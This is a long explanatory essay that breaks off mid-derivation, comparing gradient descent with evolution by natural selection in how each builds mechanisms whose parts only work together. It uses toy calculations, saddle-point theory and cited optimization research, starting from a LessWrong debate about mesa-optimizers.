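# Gradient descent changes all parameters at once, evolution one mutation at a time: does the difference help build parts that only work together?

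## The claim and the two procedures it compares

Engineers train almost every modern neural network with gradient descent. A network is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges all of these numbers at once, each in the direction that reduces the network's errors. In evolution by natural selection, random changes appear in the genes of individual organisms, and changes that help their carriers reproduce tend to spread. Both processes reach complicated designs through many small improvements and without a plan, so people who write about the future of AI often use one to draw conclusions about the other.

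Some mechanisms have parts that are useless until all of them are present. Biologists have worried about such mechanisms since Darwin, because a process that keeps only immediate improvements has no obvious way to assemble them. The dispute is over whether gradient descent avoids this difficulty by changing all parameters at once.

### Two opposite claims

The claim that this difference helps comes from a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the informal debate about AI risk takes place. The comment replied to a post arguing that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce "mesa-optimizers". LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* explains that the term covers any learned model that is itself an optimizer. The usual example is humans, who were produced by natural selection and pursue goals of their own. The commenter gave a reason to doubt the post's argument: gradient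 descent changes many of a network's weights in each update, while natural selection can change only one thing at a time. Under selection, each change must therefore be useful in its own right or it will not spread. The commenter concluded that gradient descent has no such requirement, and so could build algorithms that need several computational steps before they do any good, including some that evolution could never reach.

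Two doubts came up in the replies. First, a single mutation can have many effects throughout an organism's life. Second, gradient descent also seems to require each weight's change to be beneficial, only at a much finer grain.

That second doubt also appears, as a supporting argument, in *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a draft essay on the same forum that other pages there linked to by August 2025. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, has long used human evolution to argue that AI is dangerous; "x-risk" means existential risk.) According to the draft, gradient descent gives each parameter a change that would help if all the others stayed the same, so it would take a big coincidence for such changes to add up to a structure whose parts depend on one another.

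The draft's main argument is that evolution has the advantage when a computation must be repeated. A single mutation can add a physical structure to the body that then acts many times, as a gene does when it makes its protein or a neuron does when it fires. A weight in an ordinary network acts once per input. Evolution might therefore get a loop from one mutation, while gradient descent would have to build the same computation separately into many stages of the network. The draft exempts recurrent networks, which reuse their weights.

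The writer stopped partway through the draft, persuaded that the thesis was false by a paper reporting that trained transformers (the network design behind today's language models) run something like gradient descent internally. In a preface, the writer then withdraws the retraction because the result came from simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. A reader's argument in the comments seems more useful than either change of mind. The reader argues that if one optimization step inside the network already reduces its error, training will strengthen that step whether or not other layers do anything similar. In that case, an internal optimizer is a poor test of the general claim, because each of its parts is useful on its own.

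Taken literally, both claims are slightly wrong. Gradient descent adjusts all parameters at once, not one at a time as the draft says in places, and selection sometimes changes more than one thing at a time. How much of the comparison holds after these corrections depends on how each procedure works.

### Gradient descent with two parameters

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a network, and most parameters are called weights. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data, so a lower loss is better.

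Take a "network" with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, which turns an input *x* into the prediction *a* + *bx*. Suppose that the training data consist of a single example: the input is 2 and the right answer is 7. If the loss is the squared error, then

L = (*a* + 2*b* − 7)².

With both parameters at zero, the prediction is 0 and the loss is 49. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes for each parameter, with the others held fixed. The slope for *a* is 2(*a* + 2*b* − 7), which is −14 here, so raising *a* by a tiny amount lowers the loss by about fourteen times that amount. The slope for *b* is −28, twice as steep, because the input doubles *b*'s contribution to the prediction.

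The update rule subtracts from each parameter its own slope times a small number η, the learning rate:

*a* ← *a* − η · (slope for *a*)
*b* ← *b* − η · (slope for *b*)

With a learning rate of 0.05, *a* moves to 0.7 and *b* to 1.4. The prediction rises to 3.5 and the loss drops from 49 to 12.25. The procedure then computes the slopes at the new point and repeats the update.

The forum comment is right that both parameters moved in the same step. But each slope describes the effect of moving one parameter while the other stays fixed, and the rule has no term for the effect of moving them together. Moving *a* alone would have lowered the loss by 9.31, and moving *b* alone would have lowered it by 31.36. Those gains add up to 40.67, but moving both lowered the loss by only 36.75, because the two moves partly correct the same error. When the learning rate is reduced to 0.001, the mismatch almost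 disappears, with separate gains that add up to 0.9767 and a joint gain of 0.9751. In general, the separate gains add up to nearly the joint gain when the steps are small enough.

Real networks differ from the toy example mainly in scale. A large language model has billions of parameters, and the backpropagation algorithm computes all of their slopes in one backward sweep, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Engineers also average the slopes over a batch of examples from the data, so each step follows an estimate of the true gradient.

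### Mutation, selection and fixation

Fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success, is evolution's counterpart to the loss, except that selection favors higher values rather than lower ones. LessWrong's *Evolution* treats relative reproductive fitness as the single criterion that selection optimizes, which makes the comparison with a loss tempting.

Evolution acts on mutations, such as copying errors that swap one letter of DNA for another, delete a stretch, or duplicate a whole gene. Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism. Geneticists express a mutation's effect on reproduction as a selection coefficient, *s*. If *s* is 0.01, carriers leave on average one percent more offspring than non-carriers. A new mutation starts in one individual, and even a helpful one often dies out early by chance. A mutation that spreads to every member of the population has reached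 fixation.

The idea that evolution changes one thing at a time comes from an idealization in which useful mutations are so rare that each one either spreads through the whole population or is lost before the next appears. In a large population, however, several variants can spread at once, and sexual reproduction brings together variants that arose in different families. The commenter's premise describes the idealized case well, but real populations depart from it to very different degrees.

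Gradient descent has no counterpart to fixation. There is one network, every update takes effect immediately, and nothing needs to spread.

### What it means for each stage to pay

A hypothetical bacterium lives beside food it can't digest because it lacks two enzymes. Enzyme A turns the food into an intermediate substance, and enzyme B turns the intermediate into something the cell can use. The bacterium's fitness is 1 with neither enzyme and 1.05 with both. With only A, it accumulates an intermediate it can't use, and with only B, it has nothing for B to work on. Either enzyme alone therefore leaves fitness at 1, or slightly lower because making an enzyme takes energy.

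If each stage must raise fitness, then A has to do so before B exists, or B before A. In this example neither does, so selection does not favour the first step, even though the complete pathway would be beneficial. How serious this problem is depends on the intermediate stage. If A is useful for some other purpose, the problem goes away. If A makes no difference to fitness, it may still spread by chance. If A is harmful, selection works against it, and under a strict reading of the requirement the pathway could not evolve.

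Neural networks also have mechanisms whose parts only work together. A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out an identifiable computation, and often one part of it produces an intermediate result that a later part uses. Producing that result does not lower the loss if nothing downstream uses it, and the later part has only noise to work with if nothing upstream produces it.

A change to a parameter counts as helpful in a precise but rather weak sense if the slope is not zero, so that a tiny move in the right direction lowers the loss with everything else as it currently is. That last condition matters because training normally starts from small random weights, so the later part of a potential circuit usually already responds to the earlier part, though faintly and more or less arbitrarily. The bacterium with A and no B has no such head start. Whether a faint connection is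 enough for a circuit to start developing depends on how the parts interact, and neither forum claim settles that.

### Timing, size and direction

The original comment treats three differences between the procedures as one: whether changes happen at the same time, whether they can be arbitrarily small, and whether their direction is computed or random. A procedure can have one of these features without the others, and computer scientists have built some that mix them. Coordinate descent, for example, follows slopes but changes one parameter at a time. Some researchers evolve neural networks by adding random noise to all the weights of the best performers and keeping whichever offspring do well. This changes all the weights at once without computing a direction.

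| Procedure | What changes in one step | Size of the change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | All parameters | As small as the engineer likes | Computed from slopes |
| Coordinate descent | One parameter | As small as the engineer likes | Computed from a slope |
| Random noise plus selection | All parameters | As small as the engineer likes | Random |
| Evolution with rare mutations | One mutation | Discrete; half a mutation is impossible | Random |

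The comment stresses timing, but changing many things at once seems to help little on its own. If a thousand random changes hit an organism in one generation, most of those that had any effect would do damage. Selection can test combinations because it acts on whole organisms. If enzymes A and B turned up in the same bacterium, selection would favour the pair for what they do together. But that could take a very long time, because if each arises independently in one birth in a million, both arise together in only one birth in a trillion. Gradient descent changes both parts in every step, but it sets each change by a separate slope rather than by testing the combination.

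The size of the steps looks like stronger support for the claim. Gradient descent can in principle build on a part that lowers the loss by only a billionth, because the loss still has a slope, whereas in a finite population chance swamps an advantage that small. Each change must still help, but it can help far less. In practice there is still a minimum, because computers round their numbers and batches of data are noisy. Small steps also have a disadvantage, because they have to pass through the intermediate values, and the loss along the way matters. A mutation that duplicates a gene adds a large working component all at once, which is the kind of jump behind the draft's claim that evolution has the advantage.

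Gradient descent can compute a slope for each of a billion parameters, showing which direction to change each one. This makes the search much faster than blind trial wherever there is a slope to follow. But slopes are local information, so they don't show whether a distant combination of values would work well. Where every slope is exactly zero, the update rule leaves the network unchanged, while mutations keep arising.

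So the comment's conclusion does not follow from its premise. Gradient descent does change many weights together, but this would remove the need for each part to be useful on its own only if the procedure also worked out the changes as a set, and the update rule does not. The draft's premise is also true, once "one at a time" is changed to "each as if the others stood still". But its conclusion also assumes that faint, half-formed versions of the parts give each other no usable gradient. The disagreement depends on whether that is so, which is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

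Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they are best considered separately because their weaknesses differ. Mathematical results are exact, but most cover networks much simpler than the ones people use. Population genetics shows how strictly evolution requires each mutation to be useful on its own, which matters because the comparison could be wrong about evolution as well as about gradient descent. Experiments on small networks, and on evolving microbes and programs, let researchers set a task whose parts are known in advance and watch whether those parts get built. Records of language models during training come closest to the systems the dispute is about, but nobody designed the mechanisms in those models, so it is harder to tell which parts were useful before the rest arrived.

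## Theory: what one gradient step knows about joint changes

In the toy example, the gains from moving each parameter separately added up to nearly the joint gain when the steps were small. The same is true of every smooth loss, for a reason that also shows how little a single step gains from changing all the parameters together rather than separately.

### Why small changes add up

Suppose that a step changes two parameters by the amounts δ₁ and δ₂, and that the loss has slopes g₁ and g₂ at the starting point. A standard expansion from calculus gives the change in the loss as

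ΔL = (g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂) + ½(h₁₁δ₁² + h₂₂δ₂²) + h₁₂δ₁δ₂ + smaller terms.

The first bracket is the first-order part, which multiplies each slope by the change in its own parameter. The second bracket corrects for how each slope changes as its own parameter moves. Both brackets would be the same if the two parameters moved separately. Only the cross term, h₁₂δ₁δ₂, depends on moving them together. Here, h₁₂ measures how much the slope for one parameter changes when the other moves.

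In the toy example h₁₂ was 4, so the first step's changes of 0.7 and 1.4 gave a cross term of 3.92. The sum of the separate gains exceeded the joint gain by this amount. The cross term is proportional to the product of the two changes, so it shrinks much faster than the first-order part as the learning rate falls. A learning rate 50 times smaller made the gap 2,500 times smaller.

With more parameters there are more cross terms, one for each pair, but the first-order part is still a simple sum. So for very small steps, the slopes are enough to predict the effect of any joint change. Of all joint changes of the same tiny length, the one that lowers the loss most moves each parameter in proportion to its own slope. Gradient descent already takes this step, so trying every combination would not find a better one.

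The complaint that gradient descent treats each parameter as if the others stood still is weaker for tiny steps, because the assumption then causes negligible error. But this also weakens the claim that changing all parameters at once helps build parts that only work together. A combination of tiny changes can't have a first-order benefit unless at least one of the changes has a first-order benefit by itself.

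### Where every slope is zero

A sum of zeros is zero, so where all the slopes vanish, no joint move helps to first order. A larger joint move may still help a great deal. The simplest case is a "network" that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the input is 1 and the right answer is also 1, a convenient loss is

L = ½(1 − *ab*)².

The slope for *a* is −*b*(1 − *ab*), and the slope for *b* is −*a*(1 − *ab*). With this multiplicative coupling, the output depends on the product *ab*, so the slope for each part scales with the size of the other.

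At *a* = *b* = 0 both slopes are zero and the loss is 0.5. Changing either parameter alone, by any amount, leaves the product at zero and the loss at 0.5. Moving both to 1 would remove the loss, and even moving both to 0.1 would lower it to 0.49005, but gradient descent makes neither move because its update is zero. This starting point, which corresponds to the bacterium with neither enzyme, is a saddle point, a place where all slopes are zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

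This case settles part of an argument on LessWrong between the AI researcher Leo Gao and a commenter on Gao's September 2021 post. The commenter imagined a model that relies on two different computations, each with a fault. Repairing either fault alone would barely reduce the loss, so the slopes on the faulty weights would be close to zero and gradient descent wouldn't fix them. Gao replied that if changing both parts together would affect the loss, gradient descent would do it. Gao claimed that if a differentiable function has zero slope in each of two parameters, changing both can't affect the function either.

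Gao's mathematical statement is correct in the limit as the step size approaches zero, which is how Gao first put it, but it fails for ordinary step sizes, as the product at zero shows. The commenter was right about what the update rule would do.

With small random starting weights, the gradient is nonzero even near the saddle point, so gradient descent can make progress. We can then ask how much of that progress comes from changing the parameters together.

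### Moving together and taking turns

If the same network starts at *a* = *b* = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the product is 0.01 and both slopes are −0.099. The update raises each parameter by 0.0099, to 0.1099, and the new product is about 0.01208.

| Change | Rise in the product *ab* |
|---|---|
| *a* alone | 0.00099 |
| *b* alone | 0.00099 |
| Extra from moving both together | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.00208 |

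Less than five percent of the rise comes from combining the two changes. The rest would have come from making them separately, as each lowers the loss by itself.

A more direct comparison alternates the updates, first moving *a* to 0.1099 while *b* stays fixed. The recomputed slope for *b* is slightly steeper because *a* has grown, and *b* moves to 0.11087. The product has risen by 0.00218, slightly more than under the simultaneous update. It passes one half after 24 simultaneous steps or 23 alternating rounds. Alternating works because the first part's change affects the second part's slope at the next update.

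Updating one parameter at a time takes longer, though. Each round contains two updates, so 23 rounds are 46 updates. The extra time is minor with two parameters, but with a billion the procedure would be far too slow, because each backpropagation sweep computes the gradient for every parameter and only one would be updated. Simultaneous updating is therefore a huge practical advantage, but in this example the advantage is speed, and both procedures reach the same solution.

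Computer scientists have compared the two procedures on matrix factorization, where the task is to find two tables of numbers whose product reproduces a given table. This is the *ab* problem with many entries. *Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2023) mainly proves results about the alternating version, but it reports in a footnote that the alternating and simultaneous versions behaved similarly across many experiments. The footnote is only a passing remark, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

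In *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to save memory by splitting each model's layers into three blocks and training one block at a time with the other two frozen. They tested this on small image classifiers and on language models with 150 million to 7 billion parameters. In most cases the language models predicted text about as well as models trained all at once, or better. If a useful mechanism had one part in the first third of the network and another in the last third, the two parts could never have changed in the same step.

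This is suggestive, but far from a direct test. The larger models were trained on small datasets, and Liu and colleagues measured overall performance rather than looking for particular mechanisms. All the parameters within a block still changed together, so a mechanism could have formed inside one block.

*BAdam* (2024) uses a similar scheme to adjust an already trained language model one block at a time, taking several steps on each block before moving to the next. *MISA* (2025) also works block by block, but its blocks are smaller, sometimes single components of a layer, and it chooses among them based on the estimated size of their gradients. *BAdam* provides less evidence about how mechanisms first form, because the model it starts with already contains most of its mechanisms.

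### What the gradient leaves out

The cross term in the *ab* example was small and helpful, but in a deep network it can be large and can work against the update. In *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warn that the gradient gives the right change for each layer on the assumption that the other layers do not change. In practice, all the layers change at once, which can have unexpected results.

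Their example is a chain of layers with one weight each, so that the output is

ŷ = x · w₁ · w₂ · … · wₗ.

To make the output slightly smaller, gradient descent subtracts εgᵢ from each weight, where ε is the learning rate and gᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. Multiplying out the new weights gives the first-order change given by the gradient, plus many other terms. One of them is ε²g₁g₂ times the product of the remaining weights. This term is negligible if those weights are small, but it can grow exponentially with the number of layers if they are greater than 1.

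With the same learning rate, the gradient can predict the effect of a step accurately in one network and badly in another. Two networks each have ten layers, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. In the first, every weight is 1. The gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.1, and it actually falls by 0.096. In the second, every weight is 1.5, and the output starts at 57.7. The gradient predicts a fall of 148, which would take the output far below zero, but the actual fall is 54.7.

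The chapter therefore treats simultaneous updating as a coordination problem for engineers to manage. It recommends batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard average and spread, so that a change in the early layers disturbs the later ones less. This fits poorly with the idea that gradient descent is good at coordinated change. The update rule does not control the cross terms. These terms helped in the *ab* example but got in the way in the chain and in the first toy example.

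Some procedures, such as Newton's method, take the cross terms into account. Newton's method uses the full table of numbers like h₁₂, called the Hessian, to calculate all the changes together. For *k* parameters the table has *k*² entries, and using it in the standard way takes computation proportional to *k*³, which is too much for large networks. Using the cross terms also doesn't guarantee a better step. At *a* = *b* = 0.1, where gradient descent raises both parameters, Newton's method moves both to about −0.002, almost exactly onto the saddle point. This can happen because the method steps toward a point where the slopes are zero, and they are zero at a saddle point. Goodfellow and his coauthors describe a correction that adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but as the constant grows, the direction of the step approaches that of ordinary gradient descent.

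Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much some of this information helps in training language models with 150 million parameters. They used the Gauss–Newton method, a variant of Newton's method that avoids the trouble at saddle points by leaving out part of the Hessian. The full version used information about how layers interact, while a layer-by-layer version computed each layer's change with the other layers held fixed and then combined the changes. The full version reached the target loss in 54 steps, the layer-by-layer version in 78, and SOAP, a strong existing optimizer, in 292.

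So ignoring the interactions between layers increased the number of steps by about 40 percent, which seems modest. The layer-by-layer version needed the option of taking smaller steps to stay stable, which fits the textbook's warning. It also used smaller batches than the full version, so the missing interactions may not account for all of the extra steps.

A more important limitation for the present question is that Gauss–Newton leaves out part of the interaction between parameters. In the *ab* example, the cross-term coefficient has two pieces, *ab* and −(1 − *ab*). The first arises because both parameters correct the same error. The second arises because each parameter makes the other more useful, which is the kind of interaction a multi-part mechanism depends on. Gauss–Newton keeps only the first piece, because it treats the network's output as a straight-line function of the parameters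 during each step. Abreu and colleagues therefore did not measure how much a method would gain by also using the second piece. But their models improved very quickly without it, in only 54 large steps. All the runs began after a short warm-up with an ordinary optimizer, so the experiment did not test the very start of training.

### Two modules that must agree

Gao argues against the common picture of gradient descent as a faster genetic algorithm (a program that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the best), using an example in which changing two things together does appear to be essential. A network contains two identical modules, and a later component compares their outputs. The component passes the value on if the outputs match and produces zero or nonsense if they differ. A random mutation is very unlikely to change both modules in the same way, so almost every mutation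 ruins the network. Gao argues that gradient descent changes both modules together, because the slopes depend only on what happens at the exact point where the modules agree, not on the sharp drop in performance nearby.

A smooth version makes it possible to check this. Let *x* and *y* stand for the settings of the two modules, and let the network's score, which training tries to raise, be

f = (*x* + *y*)/2 − k(*x* − *y*)², with k = 100.

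The first part rewards higher settings and the second penalizes disagreement. Starting from *x* = *y* = 0, raising *x* alone by 0.1 adds 0.05 from the first part and subtracts a penalty of 1, so the score falls by 0.95. Raising both by 0.1 increases the score by 0.1. The penalty has zero slope where the modules agree, so at the starting point the score's slope for each module is ½, and gradient descent raises both together.

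But both slopes are positive, so a small enough increase in one module alone must also help. Raising *x* alone by *d* changes the score by *d*/2 − 100*d*², which is a gain whenever *d* is below 0.005. Then *y* can rise to match, and the two modules can keep improving in turn. The contrast in Gao's example is largely between small changes and big ones. It would still matter for evolution if no available mutation were that small.

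*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) supports this reading with a more general result. In the limit of small mutations, a simple genetic algorithm that always keeps its best solution so far behaves like gradient descent with a cap on the step size and added random noise. Random mutation and selection therefore follow the gradient on average. The result concerns an idealized program rather than a population of organisms, but Gao's post was about genetic algorithms.

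A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that gradient descent is slow on this problem because it is poorly conditioned, meaning that the score is extremely sensitive to disagreement between the modules and much less sensitive to their shared setting. Unless the modules start in perfect agreement and the line along which they agree is perfectly straight, each step leaves them slightly out of agreement, and only tiny steps keep the error small.

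The smooth version confirms this. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the gap between *x* and *y* by 1 − 400η. Moving both modules by 0.1 together takes a learning rate of 0.2, which multiplies the gap by −79. If the modules start just one millionth apart, the gap reaches 0.49 after three steps. The penalty is then about 24, while the gain from the higher settings is 0.3. For the gap to shrink, the learning rate must be below 0.005, so the modules' average rises by less than 0.0025 per step. Updating the modules in turn at a rate of 0.005 soon raises their average by 0.0025 per update, so once the modules can be even slightly out of line, moving them together is no faster than taking turns.

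*Deep Learning* uses a function of nearly the same shape, (x₁ − x₂)² + α(x₁² + x₂²), to show when coordinate descent does badly. The minimum is at zero for both variables, but the first term keeps them close to each other, so changing one at a time makes very slow progress when α is small. With α at 0.01, halving the variables takes about 70 single-variable updates. But ordinary gradient descent also needs about 70 steps, even at the largest stable learning rate. According to the chapter, Newton's method, which uses the cross term, solves the problem in one step.

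The replies to the objection debated how closely the modules have to agree. One commenter pictured a narrow band of tolerance around the line of agreement and thought symmetry would keep the modules in the middle of it. The objector answered that rounding errors, or a bend in the line, would push them off center. Another commenter argued that the band would have to be fairly wide anyway, because a component that required near-perfect agreement would fail all the time. The modules are themselves products of training, so they would never match exactly, and many networks train with dropout, which randomly switches off units and would make the modules differ even more.

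The last argument seems right, but the extra tolerance helps both procedures. In the smooth version, more tolerance means a smaller k. Lowering k from 100 to 1 lets gradient descent take steps a hundred times larger, but changes to one module can also be a hundred times larger, up to a size of 0.5, and still help.

Changing both modules together has a clearer advantage when the penalty has a sharp crease instead of a smooth bottom. Suppose the score is (*x* + *y*)/2 − |*x* − *y*|, where |*x* − *y*| is the size of the difference. When *x* and *y* are equal, raising one module alone by any amount reduces the score by half that amount, and lowering it reduces the score by more. A procedure that accepts only single changes that raise the score can never leave that point. The rule that small changes add up does not apply, because the score has no well-defined slopes at the crease.

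Gradient descent can still climb along the crease. With *x* at 0.005, *y* at 0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves *x* down to 0 and *y* up to 0.015, which overshoots the crease and lowers the score from −0.0025 to −0.0075. The second step overshoots in the other direction, to *x* = 0.015 and *y* = 0.01, and the score rises to 0.0075. Both settings are now 0.01 higher than at the start. This works partly because gradient descent keeps a step even when it lowers the score, whereas selection works against such changes.

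Real networks do contain creases. A common component, the rectified linear unit, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope jumps at zero. But the jump usually occurs at a different setting of the weights for each training example, and averaging over many examples rounds the crease off. Near a rounded crease, small enough changes to one part at a time can again improve the result.

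## Theory: how parts that multiply each other learn

In the *ab* example, gradient descent starts slowly and then speeds up because *a* and *b* multiply each other. The product took 24 steps to pass one half, and after the first twelve it had reached only 0.09. The equations for this coupling also show how long the slow start lasts and how much longer it gets when a mechanism has more than two parts.

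### Two parts

When the steps are very small, the path of gradient descent is close to a smooth curve, so we can work with rates of change instead of single steps. Time then means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and a time of 1 is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. For the loss ½(1 − *ab*)², the rates are

rate of change of *a* = *b*(1 − *ab*)
rate of change of *b* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

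The factor 1 − *ab* is the remaining error. It is close to 1 early in training, so each part grows at a rate roughly equal to the size of the other. The outcome depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting values | Time until *ab* passes one half |
|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | 0.6 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.1 | 2.3 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.01 | 4.6 |
| *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.09 | 5.3 |
| *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.1 | never |
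| *a* = *b* = 0 | never |

The first row is the fastest case, even though one part is absent. The absent part has a full slope of 1 because the other part is already in place. Similarly, if a bacterium already has enzyme B, enzyme A is useful as soon as it appears.

When two parts are both small, each has only a small slope. But starting small delays them surprisingly little, because they grow exponentially at first. Making both parts ten times smaller always adds 2.3 to the learning time, so even parts that start at one millionth need a time of only about 14.

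The delay is longer when *a* and *b* have opposite signs, because each pushes the other toward zero. The sum *a* + *b* grows in magnitude while the difference *a* − *b* shrinks. If *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at −0.09, the sum is only 0.01, but it grows until *b* crosses zero and both parts are positive. If the sum starts negative, both parts become negative, which works equally well because their product is still positive. The parts settle at the saddle point only if the sum is exactly zero.

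### The S-shaped curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations exactly. Let *u* stand for the product *ab*, *u*₀ for its starting value and *s* for its target. If the two parts start out equal, then

*u*(t) = *s* · exp(2*s*t) / (exp(2*s*t) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀).

For a target of 1 and a starting product of 0.01, the formula gives a time of 2.30 for the product to reach one half. That is 23 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the actual count was 24.

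The curve is S-shaped, with a plateau, a steep rise and a gradual leveling off. With a target of 1, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 2.2 units of time wherever the parts started. Only the wait before it varies, from 3.5 if both parts start at 0.01 to 5.8 if they start at 0.001. A sudden drop in the loss after a long plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything sudden happened inside the network. In this example, both parts grew at a steady percentage rate throughout the plateau, but their product was too small to show in the loss.

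Saxe and his coauthors also use the fact that *a*² − *b*² stays constant. Multiplying each parameter's rate of change by twice the parameter shows that *a*² and *b*² grow at the same rate. If *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 1, *a*² − *b*² stays at −1 and the parameters finish at about 0.79 and 1.27. Two parts that both start small must finish at nearly the same size, so neither can grow large while the other stays small. With steps of ordinary size the rule is only approximate, but in this example, at a learning rate of 0.1, the difference shrinks by at most one percent per step.

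The solution also describes deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers that only multiply and add. With suitable starting weights, such a network splits into separate patterns, each linking some combination of inputs to some combination of outputs. Each pattern behaves like its own *ab* pair, with the pattern's strength in the data as the target *s*. The network learns strong patterns before weak ones, each along its own S-curve. If every product starts at 0.0001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 4.6 and a pattern of strength 0.25 at time 15.6.

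Real networks are nonlinear, and no comparable exact solution covers them in general. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, reports that some choices that work well for training deep linear models also work well for highly nonlinear ones. This is encouraging but fairly loose evidence that the linear theory carries over. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of multiplicative model to derive formulas for when a network acquires new skills.

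### More than two parts

Suppose that a mechanism has N parts and that the output is the product of all of them. The slope for each part then scales with the product of the other N − 1. If all the parts have the same size *a*, the rate of change is

rate of change of *a* = *a*ᴺ⁻¹(1 − *a*ᴺ).

For two parts this gives exponential growth at first. For three or more, the growth is much slower at the start and much more abrupt at the end. If we ignore the last factor, which matters only near the end, the time for every part to grow from a starting size *a*₀ to about 1 is

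ln(1/*a*₀) for N = 2
(1/*a*₀ᴺ⁻² − 1)/(N − 2) for N > 2.

| Number of parts | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 2,500 | 25 million |

At a learning rate of 0.1, six parts that start at 0.1 need about 25,000 steps, compared with 23 for two parts. The six parts take about 94 percent of their steps to grow from 0.1 to 0.2. The loss hardly changes in that time, because the product of six parts of size 0.2 is still only 0.000064.

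The table bears fairly directly on the forum argument. Each part of a six-part mechanism has its own slope at the start, so in the weak sense every change helps, but that slope is only 0.00001. As the number of parts increases, each extra one multiplies the wait by a factor that approaches 1/*a*₀, or ten for parts that start at 0.1. Each additional lucky mutation needed in the same organism multiplies the wait by a factor more like a million. Gradient descent is therefore much faster than waiting for that kind of luck, but its wait still grows exponentially with the number of parts.

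A missing part grows much faster when others are already in place. If five of the six are at full size, the missing one has a slope of 1 and appears quickly. If the other five are at 0.5, its slope is still about 0.03. Learning is slow when many parts are faint at once, and if two or more are exactly zero, every slope is zero.

### Random starts and depth

Networks almost never start at exactly zero, which helps them avoid saddle points. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) studied smooth losses whose saddle points are all "strict", meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. They proved that gradient descent from a random start, with small enough constant steps, avoids these points with probability one. It ends at a local minimum or the loss falls forever. In the *ab* example, only starts with *a* = −*b* lead to the saddle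 point. These starts form a line, and a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of lying on it. *Distributed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2020) describes such sets as repulsive, because a path that starts slightly to one side moves farther away.

The original theorem assumed that the slopes cannot change too quickly anywhere, which is false for a product of parameters. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to cases without this assumption, and to losses whose flat points form curves, as the solutions *ab* = 1 do. According to *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), block coordinate descent also avoids strict saddle points, so the guarantee does not depend on changing all the parameters at once.

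With three or more parts, the theorem no longer covers the point where all of them are zero. The loss there has no downward curve in any direction, because changing any two parts still leaves a zero in the product. The constant differences in squares cover this case when steps are very small, because the parts can then all reach zero together only if they started at exactly the same size, which almost never happens with a random start. None of these results limits how long the escape takes. For example, six parts that start at 0.1 escape only after 25,000 steps.

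*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies a chain of layers with one weight each, whose output depends on the product of the weights. A standard method draws each starting weight at random with an average of zero and a variance of one. If the weights follow a bell curve, their average size is just under 0.8, so the product of twenty of them has an average size of about 0.01 and is usually far smaller. Shamir proved that when a good solution requires the product to move well away from zero, the number of steps gradient descent needs almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of layers. Larger steps don't solve the problem unless they are exponentially large.

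Shamir also tested chains of two to eight layers in which each layer was a 25-by-25 table of weights instead of a single number, with 50 runs per setup. The target was a matrix that reverses the sign of every input. The number of steps again grew exponentially under two of the three ways of choosing the starting weights. Shamir's explanation is that a single number cannot change from positive to negative without passing through zero, where the slopes are tiny, whereas a table of numbers can usually go around zero. In further tests with other targets, exponential slowdowns were not particularly common.

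The result therefore shows a failure that can happen, and Shamir says explicitly that it does not show that gradient methods fail on deep linear networks in general. Width matters because it provides alternative routes. A chain of single numbers is the extreme case, in which every layer must work because no other part can substitute for it.

### Weights that start in the wrong direction

Parts can be faint even when their weights are not small. Suppose the task is to reproduce a table in which each entry is a number from a list *p* multiplied by a number from a list *q*. Such a table is said to have rank one because one pair of lists is enough to build it. The network learns its own lists, *v* and *w*, and multiplies them in the same way. If *v* and *w* each have 100 entries and start at random, each will be almost perpendicular to its target, with an overlap of typically about 0.1 when the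 lists are scaled to be vectors of length 1.

With the squared-error loss, the first list changes as follows:

rate of change of *v* = *p* · (overlap of *w* with *q*) − *v* · (length of *w*)².

The first term pulls *v* toward its target in proportion to how well *w* already matches its own target. The second term shrinks all of *v*. The rule for *w* is the same with *v* and *w* swapped. If all the lists have length 1 and both overlaps are 0.1, the two terms nearly cancel in the correct direction, so the overlaps hardly grow at first while the rest of each learned list shrinks.

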